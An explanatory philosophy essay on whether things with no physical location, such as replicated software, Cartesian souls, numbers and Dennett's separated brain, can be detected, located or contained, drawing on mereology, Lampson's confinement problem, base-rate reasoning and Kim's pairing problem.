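# Can something with no physical location be detected, located or contained?

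## Location, detection, localisation and containment: the basic ideas

The physical location of a thing is the region of space that it occupies. People can usually say where a thing is without much thought, as when a bicycle is in the shed. The question is harder for a chess program that a company has sold to a few thousand customers. One customer keeps it on a laptop in Oslo, another on a phone in Lima, and a server in Virginia runs it for visitors to a website. Someone who asks where the program is could mean the disk in Oslo, all the devices that store it, or the sequence of instructions stored on each of them. It is far from obvious that a sequence of instructions has a location.

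The answer matters for three practical tasks. Detection means establishing from a thing's effects that it is present or active, whether or not anyone knows where it is. Localisation means finding the region a thing occupies or, for software, the set of machines that store or run it. Containment means keeping a thing's effects within set limits, using walls or restrictions on communication, resources or permissions. Someone who sees an escaped tiger also knows where it is and where to put the fence, but someone who detects the chess program may not know which machines it is on or how to contain it.

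### What it is to be somewhere

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Location and Mereology* (2013), Gilmore, Calosi and Costa take as basic a relation called exact location. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) A thing is exactly located at a region if it has the same size and shape as the region and stands in the same spatial relations to everything else. Loosely, its exact location is the region it fills completely and does not extend beyond, so a laptop's exact location is laptop-shaped. In looser senses, the laptop lies within the room and is "weakly" located at any region that is not completely free of it, such as the left half of the desk if it straddles the middle. Everyday localisation nearly always identifies a region that the thing lies within. For example, a police officer who traces a stolen laptop to a block of flats has identified a region that contains it,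 and searching the block narrows that region.

Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi proposed in 1999 that nothing has more than one exact location. If L(x, y) means "x is exactly located at y", the rule is that L(x, y) and L(x, z) together imply y = z. The rule allows scattered objects, which have parts in separate regions. An archipelago, for example, has a single exact location, the sum of the regions of its islands. The rule forbids multilocated objects, which are wholly present in more than one region at once. Gilmore, Calosi and Costa illustrate the difference with two objects that each look like a pair of separate discs. The scattered object has the shape of both discs taken together, so it is not circular, while the multilocated object is circular at each of its two locations.

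The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the two objects would look exactly alike and that it is tempting to think no observation could distinguish them. Readers who hold that an unobservable difference is no difference will then suspect that the case has been misdescribed.

An observer can soon tell whether a machine holds a replica or a shard of some software by isolating that machine. A replica is a complete copy that can work without the others, while a shard is one part of a program, model or file divided among machines, and works only with the other parts. This test does not settle whether a program with a thousand replicas is one multilocated thing or a thousand similar things. It is more useful to anyone who wants to stop the program, because it shows whether switching off one machine might be enough or all thousand must be switched off.

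Whether multilocation is possible depends partly on which notion of location is taken as basic. In one of two theories that Josh Parsons set out in 2007, the basic notion is weak location, where a thing is weakly located at any region that is not free of it. A thing is then exactly located at a region if it is weakly located at all and only the regions that overlap that region. If something were exactly located at both region A and region B, the regions where it was weakly located would be all and only those that overlap A, and also all and only those that overlap B. A and B would therefore overlap exactly the same regions, which would make them the same region. This definition rules out multilocation, so the supposed two-place disc is just an ordinary scattered object. The reasoning is valid, but a philosopher who already takes multilocation seriously will treat it as a reason to reject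 the definition.

Some philosophers do take seriously the idea that one thing can be wholly present in more than one place. Their candidates include properties (if redness is wholly present in every red thing), works of music, an omnipresent God and time travellers. Nikk Effingham and Jon Robson published a puzzle about time travel in 2007. A brick travels back to the same moment again and again, until there seem to be a hundred bricks side by side, and a bricklayer builds a wall out of them. All hundred are the same brick, so that brick is the wall's only proper part. But on a standard principle, anything with one proper part must have another that does not overlap it. Effingham and Robson blamed the view that an object is wholly present at each moment of its life. Gilmore avoids the problem by saying that things are parts of other things only at locations, so the brick here is one part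 of the wall and the brick over there is another. Software routinely raises the same question about counting without time travel. A security firm can report one new virus or a million infections, depending on whether it counts the program once or once for each infected machine.

John Locke set out the idea behind the ban on multilocation in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He held that one thing cannot be in two places at once, and that two things of the same kind cannot be in the same place at the same time. He used this principle to tell things apart, so that whatever is here at this instant is a different thing from whatever is over there, however alike they may be. Some scholars read this as a claim about how people identify things more than about what bodies can do, and on that reading it is a sound working rule for localisation. The file in Oslo and the file in Lima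 are two files, even if they match bit for bit, because they are in two places. The rule is awkward for the chess program itself, because it implies either that there are as many chess programs as there are machines or that the one chess program is not in those places.

Kit Fine argues against the other half of Locke's principle with a story about letters. A man burns a farewell letter into one side of a thick sheet of paper, and his wife burns her reply into the other side, so two letters seem to fill the same sheet. Some critics answer that "letter" can mean either a message or a piece of paper, and that the puzzle goes away once the speaker picks one meaning. The word "program" has the same ambiguity, which has caused a longer dispute.

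### Whether a program is anywhere at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) starts from the view that everything is either concrete, like a rock, or abstract, like the number seven. The usual tests for whether an object is abstract are whether it lacks a location in space (and, some add, in time) and whether it lacks causal power. Both tests are open to dispute. There is no settled account of causal power, and the tests can give different results for the same thing. Some philosophers argue, for example, that a state in international law began at a certain date and acts through its officials but has no spatial location of its own. The causal test is the one that bears on detection, because no instrument can register something that has no effects. Mathematicians learn about the number seven from proofs instead.

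Most people would class programs as abstract and microprocessors as physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* traces objections to this division back to James Moor, who in 1978 called it one of the myths of computer science. Moor argued that every program has some physical realisation, such as a disk or a sheet of paper, and that the earliest programs were patterns of wiring and levers. The line between software and hardware reflects a division of labour, and what one engineer counts as software another counts as hardware. Peter Suber went further in 1988, defining software as any pattern that something could read and execute. Since every physical object has some pattern, this definition makes hardware software as well. Timothy Colburn kept the two apart but called software a "concrete abstraction", because a programmer writes for any machine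 and ignores the circuits, yet software doesn't exist until some physical medium holds it.

Irmak rejects these views in *Software Is an Abstract Artifact* (2012). He argues that if "concrete" means being in space and time and "abstract" means not being in them, Colburn has given software contradictory properties. He also argues that Suber confuses having a pattern with being one, and that Suber's account gives no way to distinguish Microsoft Word from the skin of a coral snake. Irmak then considers what people might mean by a piece of software and rejects each candidate. It can't be a run of the program, because switching off the computer ends a run of Windows 7 but doesn't destroy Windows 7. It can't be a copy, because breaking a DVD destroys only that copy, or the text, because Firefox 3 had one text for Windows and another for the Mac. Nor can it be the algorithm, the language-independent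 recipe, because the algorithm changes with every update, and nobody thinks Firefox became a different browser when version 6.0.2 fixed two bugs in version 6.0.1.

Irmak concludes that people create software at a certain time and it can cease to exist, but it has no spatial location. In his view, a piece of software ceases to exist only when its authors are gone, every copy is destroyed, no machine ever runs it again and nobody remembers it. His example is NIM, a game that the British firm Ferranti built a computer to play in 1951. Even if every copy were destroyed, including the one in a Berlin museum, NIM would still exist as long as one engineer remembered it.

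Irmak openly aims to find the theory that best fits how programmers and users already talk. His account is therefore a good guide to what people mean by "the same program", but weaker evidence that some extra non-spatial item exists alongside the disks and the runs. The disagreement matters little for detection and containment, because Moor, Colburn and Irmak all accept that there are physical copies and physical runs, and a program slows a computer or empties a bank account through these. In practice, Irmak's conditions imply that wiping every disk does not get rid of a program for good while its author can still write it out again.

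It helps to distinguish a program from its copies and processes. The *program* is the abstract sequence of instructions, which is narrower than software in Irmak's sense, which survives updates. A *copy* is a physical record of the program, and it is wherever its disk or memory chip is. A *process* is a run of the program on particular hardware, and it is wherever that hardware is while the run lasts. Its operator may stop it on one machine and resume it on another. A *host* is a machine that stores or runs all or part of a program. If Irmak is right, the program itself has no location. If Moor is right, it exists only in its realisations and is wherever they are.

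### Three ways of having no location

People who say that something has no physical location can mean different things. They may mean that it is outside space altogether, like the number seven or, according to some philosophers, the human mind. They may mean that it exists in matter but not in one fixed place, like a program with a million copies or a conversation with a language model that several data centres serve in turn. Or they may only mean that nobody knows where it is, as with a stolen phone.

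The chess program can fit all of these descriptions, depending on what the speaker means. As a sequence of instructions, it may be outside space. Its copies, taken together, are in no single place, and the devices that hold them change whenever a customer buys a new phone. If a thief takes the laptop in Oslo, the copy on it has a definite location, but the owner doesn't know where it is.

There is no reason to expect the same answer in all three cases. If a thing's location is merely unknown, a better search can find it. If the thing is spread over many changing hosts, a better search finds more of them, but the list may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. Something outside space has no location to find, and whether observers can detect it depends on whether it can affect anything in space. Confusing these cases leads to bad inferences. For example, an investigator who fails to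 find a program's hosts might wrongly conclude that it has none. Similarly, even if software is an abstract artifact, it doesn't follow that the police cannot seize the server it runs on.

Software agents, which are programs that choose and take actions toward a goal, raise a further question about place. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had argued that AI research should build on mobile robots, which have bodies in a real environment. Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and much cheaper to experiment in. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, likewise proposed autonomous agents as the proper objects of study for embodied AI. Chandrasekharan and Esfandiari (2000), in *Software Agents and Situatedness: Being Where?*, asked where such an agent is situated. They observed that software agents have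 no bodies and exist in a world quite unlike a robot's, and they found that design lessons do not carry over directly between robots and software agents. They concluded that being situated must mean something other than being in the world for a software agent.

That claim is about design and does not identify a place to search. But it suggests that "where is the agent?" combines two questions, where the process runs and where it acts. If an agent on the server in Virginia changes a price in the database of a shop in Lima, the shopkeeper will notice the new price long before anyone finds the server.

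### Detection, and why most alarms can be false

Detection of this kind means inferring a cause from its effects. A household whose electricity bill doubles can be fairly sure that something in the house is drawing extra power, without knowing which appliance it is. An engineer who sees a computer sending messages that nobody wrote can be fairly sure that some process is sending them. The strength of the inference depends on how often the effect occurs without the suspected cause and, as people tend to forget, on how common that cause was to begin with.

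Suppose that 1 machine in 10,000 hosts a certain hidden program. Someone has a test with a sensitivity of 99%, so that it gives an alarm on 99 of every 100 machines that do host the program, and a false-positive rate of 1%, so that it also gives an alarm on 1 of every 100 machines that do not. This sounds like an excellent test. Run it on a million machines:

- 100 machines host the program, and the test gives an alarm on 99 of them.
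- 999,900 machines are clean, and the test gives an alarm on 9,999 of these.
- Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are true, which is just under 1%.

Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The probability that a machine hosts the program, given an alarm, is (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.0098. There are so many clean machines that a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms for every true one, even though the detector catches 99% of hosts. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

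A second test with the same error rates, run only on the machines that raised an alarm, would leave about 198 of them, and half of those would be real hosts. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. Running the same test twice will usually repeat the same false alarms. The engineer can also get a higher share of true alarms from the same test by using it on a group of machines where the program is more common. If she tests only machines that already send strange messages at night, and 1 in 10 of those hosts the program, about 92% of her alarms will be true.

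A clean result is far more trustworthy than a positive one. Of the 989,902 machines that test negative, only one hosts the program. That is close to certainty for the owner of any particular machine, but less reassuring for someone who has to remove the program from the whole network, because if each host holds a replica, the one the test missed may be enough to spread it again. No better test can remove this problem completely, because perfect virus detection has been proved impossible.

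### Containment as a limit on effects

Containment can mean limiting what something can do as well as where it can go, though we naturally picture the second, as with a tiger in a cage. A gang leader in a locked cell with a telephone can still give orders, so he is hardly contained in the sense that matters. A bank clerk who may walk wherever she likes but cannot approve a payment above a fixed sum is contained in one respect, without any wall.

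Computer scientists recognised early that containment need not depend on location, because a program can do harm without moving. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else. The customer can already stop the service from reading files it shouldn't access, but also wants to stop it from passing on the data it was given. Lampson defined the confinement problem as how to constrain a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller, the program that requested its services. This definition concerns the flow of information and doesn't mention place. A service that never leaves one machine is still unconfined if it can send a few figures to its owner. Lampson also wanted a method that would work for arbitrary programs, including hostile ones. He accepted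 that confinement would stop some programs from working, as long as none could leak data.

Two of his remarks apply well beyond the computers of 1973. One is that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The same chess program may be confined on the laptop and unconfined on the server, so the question "is this program contained?" can be answered only once the speaker says which processes are meant. With thousands of hosts, someone has to impose the limit thousands of times, or at some point that all the processes depend on.

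Lampson also noted that a customer who gets wrong results from a service has those results in hand and can complain, but if the service leaks his data, there will generally be no sign of it. Detection depends on observing effects, and the customer isn't looking where the effects of a leak occur. He therefore can't safely wait to detect a leak before responding, so the limits have to be in place before the program runs.

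Containment in the broader sense covers not only secrets but also limits on how much computing power a process may use, how much money it may spend and which accounts it may open. Some of these limits can be enforced without knowing where the process is. Somebody must find a machine to unplug it, but an account's administrator can cancel a password knowing only that the process uses it, even if nobody has found the machine the process runs on. The process can still do anything that doesn't require the password.

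## A mind outside space: Elisabeth, Descartes and the pairing problem

René Descartes held that a human being consists of a body, which takes up space, joined to a mind or soul, which thinks and takes up no space. Philosophers call this view substance dualism. Descartes was also an interactionist, meaning that he thought mind and body act on each other. If he was right, every person has a mind that has no location but can raise an arm and feel a toothache. This makes the mind a harder case than the number seven, which also has no location but has no physical effects.

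### Elisabeth's question

Elisabeth of Bohemia (1618–1680) was living in exile in The Hague when she wrote to Descartes on 6 May 1643 to ask how the soul could move the body if it was only a thinking substance. In Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), she reasons that how a thing moves depends on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, or on the shape and surface of whatever does the pushing. Pushing requires contact, and only an extended thing has a shape and a surface. Descartes's soul has no extension, so it can't touch anything, and it is hard to see how else it could move an arm. She therefore asked him what the soul is, as distinct from what it does.

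Descartes answered on 21 May that people go wrong when they use the notion suited to one subject to explain another. We understand bodies through the notion of extension and the soul through the notion of thought. To understand how the soul moves the body, we need a third notion, the union of the two, which can't be explained in terms of the others. To try to show that people already have this notion, he compared the soul with weight. Many philosophers had thought of a rock's weight as a real thing, distinct from the rock, that carried it toward the centre of the earth. They found this easy to grasp without imagining one surface pressing on another. Descartes thought they were wrong about rocks and had misapplied an idea that we have in order to understand how our own souls move our bodies.

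Elisabeth was not persuaded. On 10 June she replied that Descartes himself had promised to prove that weight doesn't work in this way, so she didn't see why a mistaken theory of falling rocks should convince anyone that an immaterial thing can push a body. It might as well convince them of the opposite. She wrote that she would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul than to grant that something immaterial could move a body. She was also puzzled that some vapour in the body could take away the soul's power to reason, when the soul can supposedly exist without the body and has nothing in common with it. *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul* (Stencil 2023) treats this "vapors problem" as separate from the problem of how soul and body make causal contact.

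In his letter of 28 June, Descartes wrote that ordinary life and conversation teach people that the soul moves the body. Philosophical meditation only obscures this, he said, because nobody can clearly conceive of soul and body as two things and as one thing at the same time. He conceded that Elisabeth could attribute matter and extension to the soul if she found that easier, since doing so is simply thinking of the soul as united with the body. She would then notice that the body's extension has a definite place, from which it keeps out every other body, and that the extension of a thought does not.

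Elisabeth went further in her reply of 1 July. Her senses showed that the soul moves the body, she wrote, but she could not learn how from them, her intellect or her imagination. She suggested that the soul might have properties unknown to her and Descartes, and might even be extended, since thinking doesn't require extension but doesn't rule it out. She thought this idea had the advantage of getting rid of a scholastic doctrine that the soul is wholly present in the whole body and wholly present in each part of it, which would make the soul multilocated. Nobody has found a reply from Descartes.

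Elisabeth and Descartes both thought that people can detect the activity of their own souls without knowing how it works. A person notices that she decides to raise her arm and that the arm then goes up. She would notice exactly the same thing if her brain did the deciding. Her experience is good evidence that something in her moves the arm, but much weaker evidence that what moves it is outside space.

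### Henry More's extended spirits

Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who began writing to Descartes in December 1648, accepted what Elisabeth had only suggested as a possibility. He held that whatever exists is somewhere in space, including God, angels and souls, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry More* explains. His reason was much like hers. He thought that a soul's essential activity is to start movement and that it has to be where the body is to do so, according to the encyclopedia article *More, Henry (1614–1687)*. More came to call people who denied extension to spirits "nullibists", from the Latin for "nowhere".

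According to More, a spirit is extended but differs from a body because it can pass through bodies and other spirits, can contract and expand, and can't be cut into pieces. Critics in his own time and since have complained that he never explained why an extended thing should be indivisible. Blank (2013), in *Henry More on Spirits, Light, and Immaterial Extension*, suggests that More's comparison of spirits with light may partly explain this.

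In More's account, spirits have a location, but no wall could hold one. More mocked the alchemist Thomas Vaughan for implying that the soul of the world could be "barrel'd up or bottled up", since an immaterial thing would pass through the barrel. A spirit would also be hard to find, because it would displace no air on entering a room and would pass through the furniture. An observer could learn of it only from what it did there.

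Henry More thought he had evidence of this kind. He believed that mechanical causes couldn't explain gravity, and he attributed it to an immaterial "Spirit of Nature" that pervades the world. He also collected stories of witchcraft and apparitions that he thought well attested. The scientists Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke objected that they could explain the same things more simply without the Spirit of Nature. If they were right, gravity was little evidence for it.

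### Two guns and two souls

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought the usual complaint about souls and bodies, that such different things cannot interact, was incomplete. He wrote that it "only expresses a vague, inchoate dissatisfaction" (quoted in McKay's *Problems with the "Problems" with Psychophysical Causation*). It isn't obvious why a cause must resemble its effect. Kim offered a more exact argument, called the pairing problem, in the essay "Lonely Souls" (2001) and the book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

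Two guns, A and B, go off at the same moment, and two people, Adam and Bob, die at the same moment. What makes it true that gun A killed Adam and gun B killed Bob, and not the other way round? Kim answers that gun A was at a certain distance and direction from Adam, so its bullet reached him, and gun B was similarly placed with respect to Bob. Kim is asking what this fact consists in, not how anyone finds it out. The positions of the guns and the paths of the bullets determine which gun killed Adam, even if a detective never discovers which one it was.

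Suppose two souls in exactly the same state perform the same act of will at the same moment, and an arm goes up. What makes it true that the first soul raised the arm and the second didn't? Neither soul is nearer to the arm, and no path leads to it from either. The souls' characters can't explain the difference, because the two are exactly alike. Saying that the arm belongs to the first soul doesn't explain it either if "belongs to" just means that this soul is the one that can move it, because that is the fact that needs explaining.

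Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, sets out the argument in premises, which in simpler words are these:

1. If two things differ in what they can affect, they must differ either in their intrinsic properties (what each is like in itself) or in their relations to the things they affect.
2. If interactionism is true, two minds that are exactly alike could still differ in their power over two brains that are exactly alike.
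3. If interactionism is true, minds have no relation to their brains of a kind that could account for this difference.
4. So interactionism is false.

Premise 2 implies that the difference doesn't lie in the minds themselves. By premise 1, it must then lie in some relation between minds and brains, and that relation can't be causal or the explanation would be circular. Spatial position would work, but a mind outside space has no position, and Kim could find no alternative.

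The argument applies to souls whatever they are made of. In the lecture notes *Arguments against dualism*, Speaks (2006) stresses that Kim's target is any cause that lacks a location, and that Kim raises the same problem for one soul acting on another. The souls in Kim's title are lonely because they could not influence a body, learn anything from one, or reach each other. Speaks adds that the argument, if it works, also refutes dualists who hold that bodies affect minds but minds never affect bodies, since that view also requires pairing a body with a mind. The argument would leave open only the possibility of minds that neither cause anything nor are affected by anything.

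### Putting souls in space

Henry More would have denied premise 3. If Alice's soul is in her body, its position explains why it moves her arm and not Bob's. Biola University's *why does my soul act on my particular body* makes the same point about present-day dualists who place souls in or throughout their bodies.

Kim thought that giving souls a location wouldn't help. A dualist who says that a soul is wherever the body it moves is would be arguing in a circle, because the soul's location was supposed to explain why it is paired with that body. If two souls overlapped one brain, both would have the same spatial relation to it, and nothing would settle which of them raised the arm. More's souls, which pass freely through one another, are therefore badly suited to solving the problem. The dualist could reply that souls keep each other out of the places they occupy, but bodies do that, and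 Kim wondered why such a soul wouldn't count as a material object. He also asked how a soul in space would have enough structure to produce the complicated effects in the brain that an action requires.

Shiller replies that a difficult question is not an argument. The standard arguments for dualism concern the nature of mental properties and do not settle whether minds have a location. This seems right, so Kim has not ruled out souls with a location. But Shiller thinks the last of Kim's questions points to a worse problem.

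Suppose Alice decides to pick up a cup of tea. Her mind has to affect the correct brain and, within it, excite certain neurons out of billions, many of them far apart, and leave alone neighbours that are physically almost indistinguishable. If a soul affects just the neurons it overlaps, then it must have a very contorted shape, which must change from moment to moment as she reaches, grips and lifts. Something must also explain why deciding to lift the cup gives her soul the right shape for lifting it. Worse, the soul's shape would determine which neurons it excites, so it would be more or less an accident that this shape went with the decision to lift the cup and not the decision to stamp a foot. Dualists who believe that our decisions matter won't want to say this.

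### The other replies and what they cost

A dualist who wants to keep souls out of space can still deny premise 3 by naming some other relation. Descartes had already named one, the union of soul and body. Kim complained that the word "united" names the mystery without clearing it up. McKay answers that the dualist may treat union as basic and unanalysable, because explanations of distance and direction eventually run out too. That is true, but a surveyor can measure the distance from gun A to Adam without anyone firing the gun, whereas the only sign of union is the influence it is supposed to explain. Shiller allows that scientists often posit things they barely understand, but he objects that a mind would need many unions, or one very complicated union, to affect the right neurons, and that nobody can say how these would form as a brain develops.

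Some philosophers deny premise 2 instead. They suggest that each mind has hidden properties that fit only one brain, as a key fits a lock. This is more plausible if brains produce minds, because a brain could then give its mind the matching properties. Shiller thinks this might work for whole brains. But a mind must separately affect tens or hundreds of thousands of groups of neurons, and matching it to each group would take an enormous number of hidden properties that scientists have no other reason to believe in.

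The boldest critics deny premise 1. Audi defends primitive causal relations in "Primitive causal relations and the pairing problem" (2011), and Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn argue similarly in "No Pairing Problem" (2011). In their view, one thing may simply cause another, without any further relation that makes it so. Critics often support this with causes that work by chance. In one example, two identical devices sit on opposite sides of a screen, equally far from it, and each has an even chance of producing a flash in the middle. Both switch on and one flash appears. If just one of the devices caused it, neither their positions nor their properties determine which, so the pairing can be a brute fact even among ordinary things in space. Kim's defenders could answer that there is no fact about which device did it, and it is hard to see how an experiment would decide between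 the two views. Saad responds to the objection with two repairs to Kim's argument in "Indeterministic Causation and Two Patches for the Pairing Argument" (2017).

Shiller argues that even if brute causation is possible, it leaves too much unexplained. If nothing explains why Alice's mind moves Alice's arm today, then nothing explains why it does so again tomorrow, and minds could just as easily swap brains every morning. Yet people's minds and bodies seem to stay together for life, and such regularity usually has an explanation. Shiller therefore prefers a weaker version of premise 1, on which each unexplained difference in causal power makes a theory less plausible without refuting it. An interactionist who relies on brute causation needs such differences for billions of human minds, as well as for the minds of other animals.

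John Foster, whom Kim credits with first raising the worry in 1968, proposed that some laws of nature could apply to particular individuals. It might be a law that whenever *this* mind makes a certain decision, *this* brain changes in a certain way. Premise 1 would then be false, since two minds could be exactly alike and related to everything in the same way, yet have different powers because different laws apply to them. Such a law would also prevent the morning swap by keeping Alice's mind paired with her brain from one day to the next. But the known laws of physics apply to anything with a given mass or charge, not to particular electrons. Foster's proposal requires separate laws for every person, including people who haven't been born yet.

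Speaks mentions another possible weakness in Kim's argument. It seems to exclude action at a distance, which some interpretations of quantum mechanics allow. This would matter if Kim needed an unbroken path from cause to effect. But two particles on opposite sides of a laboratory have positions that could pair them even if nothing travels between them, whereas a soul outside space has no position.

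Every reply to the argument requires the dualist to accept something with no clear parallel elsewhere in nature, which is a reason to doubt interactionism. This doesn't prove that a mind outside space is impossible, because nobody has shown that premise 1 must be true. Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, still regards the pairing problem as the best way to put the old objection that souls and bodies cannot interact.

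### Numbers, which cause nothing

The pairing problem doesn't arise for numbers, because nobody thinks that numbers move anything. Numbers raise a different problem, which Paul Benacerraf set out in his 1973 paper "Mathematical Truth". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, he wanted an account of mathematical truth to meet two conditions. First, mathematical sentences should have the same kind of meaning as other sentences. "There are two primes between 10 and 14" looks just like "There are two pubs between the church and the station", which is true only if there really are two pubs. So the sentence about primes seems to be true only if the numbers 11 and 13 really exist. Second, the account should leave room for people to know mathematical truths.

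It is hard to meet both. Benacerraf assumed that to know something, a person must have some causal connection with whatever makes it true. Someone walking to the station has such a connection with the pubs, because light from them reaches the person's eyes. But if the number 11 is outside space and causes nothing, nobody has such a connection with it. So if numbers really exist, it looks as though no mathematician knows anything about them.

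Few philosophers still accept this version of the problem. *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* points out that the causal theory of knowledge also fails outside mathematics, for example with knowledge of general truths. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory, meant it only for empirical knowledge and later gave it up. But the problem remains without the theory. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are supposed to be mostly true, and if numbers have no influence on anyone, somebody needs to explain why their accuracy isn't an extraordinary coincidence.

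W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam gave what is probably the best-known reason for believing in numbers anyway. They argued that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories can't do without, and that physicists can't state their laws without numbers. If they are right, we have the same sort of reason to believe in numbers as in electrons, which nobody has seen either.

Many instruments would give different readings if electrons did not exist, but none would if the number seven did not exist. The physicist would only lose a way of stating what the instruments show. So the argument from science may give someone a good reason to believe in numbers, but it is not a way of detecting them, because no effect has a number as its cause. The argument also gives little support to the large parts of mathematics that no scientist uses.

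### What an observer could find out

Unlike a number, a soul that acts on the brain could in principle be detected. The evidence would be a neuron that fired when the physical influences on it should have left it quiet. Kim doubted that anyone would find such a neuron, because he accepted the causal closure of the physical, the principle that any physical event with a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk defends the principle by noting that scientists have often found physical causes for events that once seemed mysterious. McKay replies that past success doesn't guarantee success in every case, and follows Foster in saying that scientists know too little about the brain to be sure. He may be right, but this ignorance also makes a soul harder to detect. When a neuron fires for no apparent reason, an unmeasured electrical or chemical influence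 is a far more likely explanation than a soul.

Suppose an observer somehow ruled out every physical cause of Alice's arm rising. She would have detected something, but if Kim is right that only spatial relations can pair a cause with its effect, nothing could pair the movement with one soul rather than another. Kim would conclude that no soul caused it. Someone who accepts brute causation can say that one particular soul raised the arm, but observers would still have no way to find out which one. Asking Alice wouldn't help. Her answer is a movement of her mouth, so it raises the same question as the movement of her arm, and if another, exactly similar soul had taken over her body overnight, she would give the same answer.

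Neither Descartes nor Kim discussed containment, so what follows is an inference from these arguments. A wall can't contain something that has no location. But if a soul can affect the world only by moving a body, then restraining that body contains the soul, in the sense of limiting what it can do. Handcuffs or an anaesthetic would be enough. If souls could switch bodies, containing one would require restraining every body it was able to move.

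## A person whose brain and body are apart: Dennett's "Where Am I?"

In *Where Am I?* (1978), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a man who has no soul outside space, and whose brain is in one city and body in another. Radio links between them determine which brain moves which body, so Kim's pairing problem doesn't arise. The man can find out exactly where every part of him is, but he still can't decide where he is.

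Dennett thought of the story in 1976 while driving to give a talk at Vassar College, and improvised it for his audience that evening. He tells it in the first person, as if it had happened to him.

### A brain in Houston

In "Where Am I?", the Pentagon asks the narrator to retrieve an atomic warhead stuck about a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead gives off radiation that damages the brain but apparently no other part of the body, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat. Wherever they cut a nerve, they fit two tiny radio transceivers, one on the brain and one on the stump in the empty skull, so that every signal still gets through. They tell him to think of this as stretching the nerves, which would no more harm his mind than moving his brain an inch inside his skull would.

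When Dennett wakes, he walks to the laboratory to see his brain in its vat. He switches off the transmitter that sends its signals to his body and slumps into the technicians' arms, which leaves little doubt that the brain is his. He is a physicalist, who thinks that minds are wholly physical, so he believes that his thinking happens in the vat. But when he thinks "here I am", "here" seems to mean the folding chair where he is sitting, outside the vat. He tries to think that he is floating in the fluid while his own eyes stare at him, but he can't do so with any conviction.

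The narrator names his brain Yorick and his body Hamlet, keeps "Dennett" for himself, and considers where Dennett might be. One answer is that he is wherever Hamlet is. He challenges this by imagining that Tom and Dick swap brains. The man with Dick's old body will say that he is Tom and recount Tom's life in intimate detail, so it seems that Tom has changed bodies. The narrator concludes that he could be separated from his body but probably not from his brain. He assumes that memory and character determine who someone is. A reader who thinks that a person is a living animal could reply that the man is Dick, with a new brain and false memories.

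Dennett may instead be wherever his brain, Yorick, is. But that would put him in a vat, not going anywhere, when he obviously seems to be outside it, planning a large lunch. The narrator admits that this objection begs the question, and looks to the law for a better argument.

### Where to try him and what to lock up

Dennett imagines flying to California, robbing a bank and getting caught while his brain is still in Texas. California might claim the trial because the robbery took place there, and Texas because his brain is there. He thinks he might get off because nobody could decide between them, though the robbery might count as a federal offence. This part of the puzzle seems fairly easy to solve, because a court that tries robberies where they happen only needs to know where the bank is, not where the robber was.

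Deciding what the state should lock up is harder. If California jails Hamlet, Yorick still lives comfortably in Texas, but if Texas jails Yorick, Hamlet can sail to Rio. The narrator would much prefer that Texas jail Yorick. The state would have to keep Yorick's life-support system running, and the narrator would hardly mind if it moved the vat from Houston to the prison at Leavenworth. He would still consider himself a free man, so he infers that jailing Yorick would not imprison him.

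That doesn't follow. A paralysed man who spends his days talking to friends on the telephone might lose very little if the police moved his bed and telephone into a cell, but he would still be in the cell. Dennett's example is better evidence that locating someone and holding him are different tasks. If the narrator is where his brain is, a guard beside the vat knows where the robber is but isn't stopping him from committing another robbery.

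The guard could prevent it by flipping the switch on the side of the vat, since Hamlet collapses when Yorick stops transmitting. Someone could also do this from a distance by jamming the radio signals. Jailing Hamlet would work too, but only until someone connected Yorick to a different body.

### Point of view as a location

The narrator's idea that he could be free while Yorick was in prison leads him to another answer, that Dennett is wherever he thinks he is. More exactly, a person is at the location of his point of view, the place from which he seems to perceive the world. An obvious objection is that this principle seems to make it impossible to be wrong about where one is, yet people get lost. The narrator replies that someone lost in the woods at least knows that he is right here, in his own body, but the narrator isn't sure that even this is true of himself.

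He also thinks of people whose point of view seems to move when they don't. A man watching a roller-coaster film in Cinerama shrieks and twists in his seat, but he is still in the cinema. Laboratory workers who use mechanical hands to handle dangerous materials in an isolation chamber can feel the weight and slipperiness of the containers. With some effort, they can shift their point of view into and out of the chamber. The narrator says it would be extravagant to suppose that the workers themselves travel in and out.

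On the flight to Tulsa he decides that he is in two places, like someone with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. This makes him a scattered object, like an archipelago. The more obviously true this seems, the less it seems to matter. It accounts for where his parts are, but he feels that he himself, and not just most of him, is going down the hole.

### The broken links and the spare brain

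The links fail one after another while the narrator is underground. He goes deaf, loses his voice and the use of his right hand, and then goes blind. When the last link breaks, he seems to be disembodied in Houston rather than buried in Oklahoma. He can now easily take up the perspective he couldn't manage in front of the vat.

The narrator thinks he has found a proof from physicalist premises that the soul is immaterial. He reasons that he moved from Tulsa to Houston at the speed of light without gaining any mass, so whatever moved must be massless. Dennett has him admit that such revelations deserve suspicion, and this one does, because it assumes that something moved. When a king dies abroad, his daughter at home becomes queen without going anywhere. Likewise, the narrator's brain and body stayed where they were, and only the connection between them changed.

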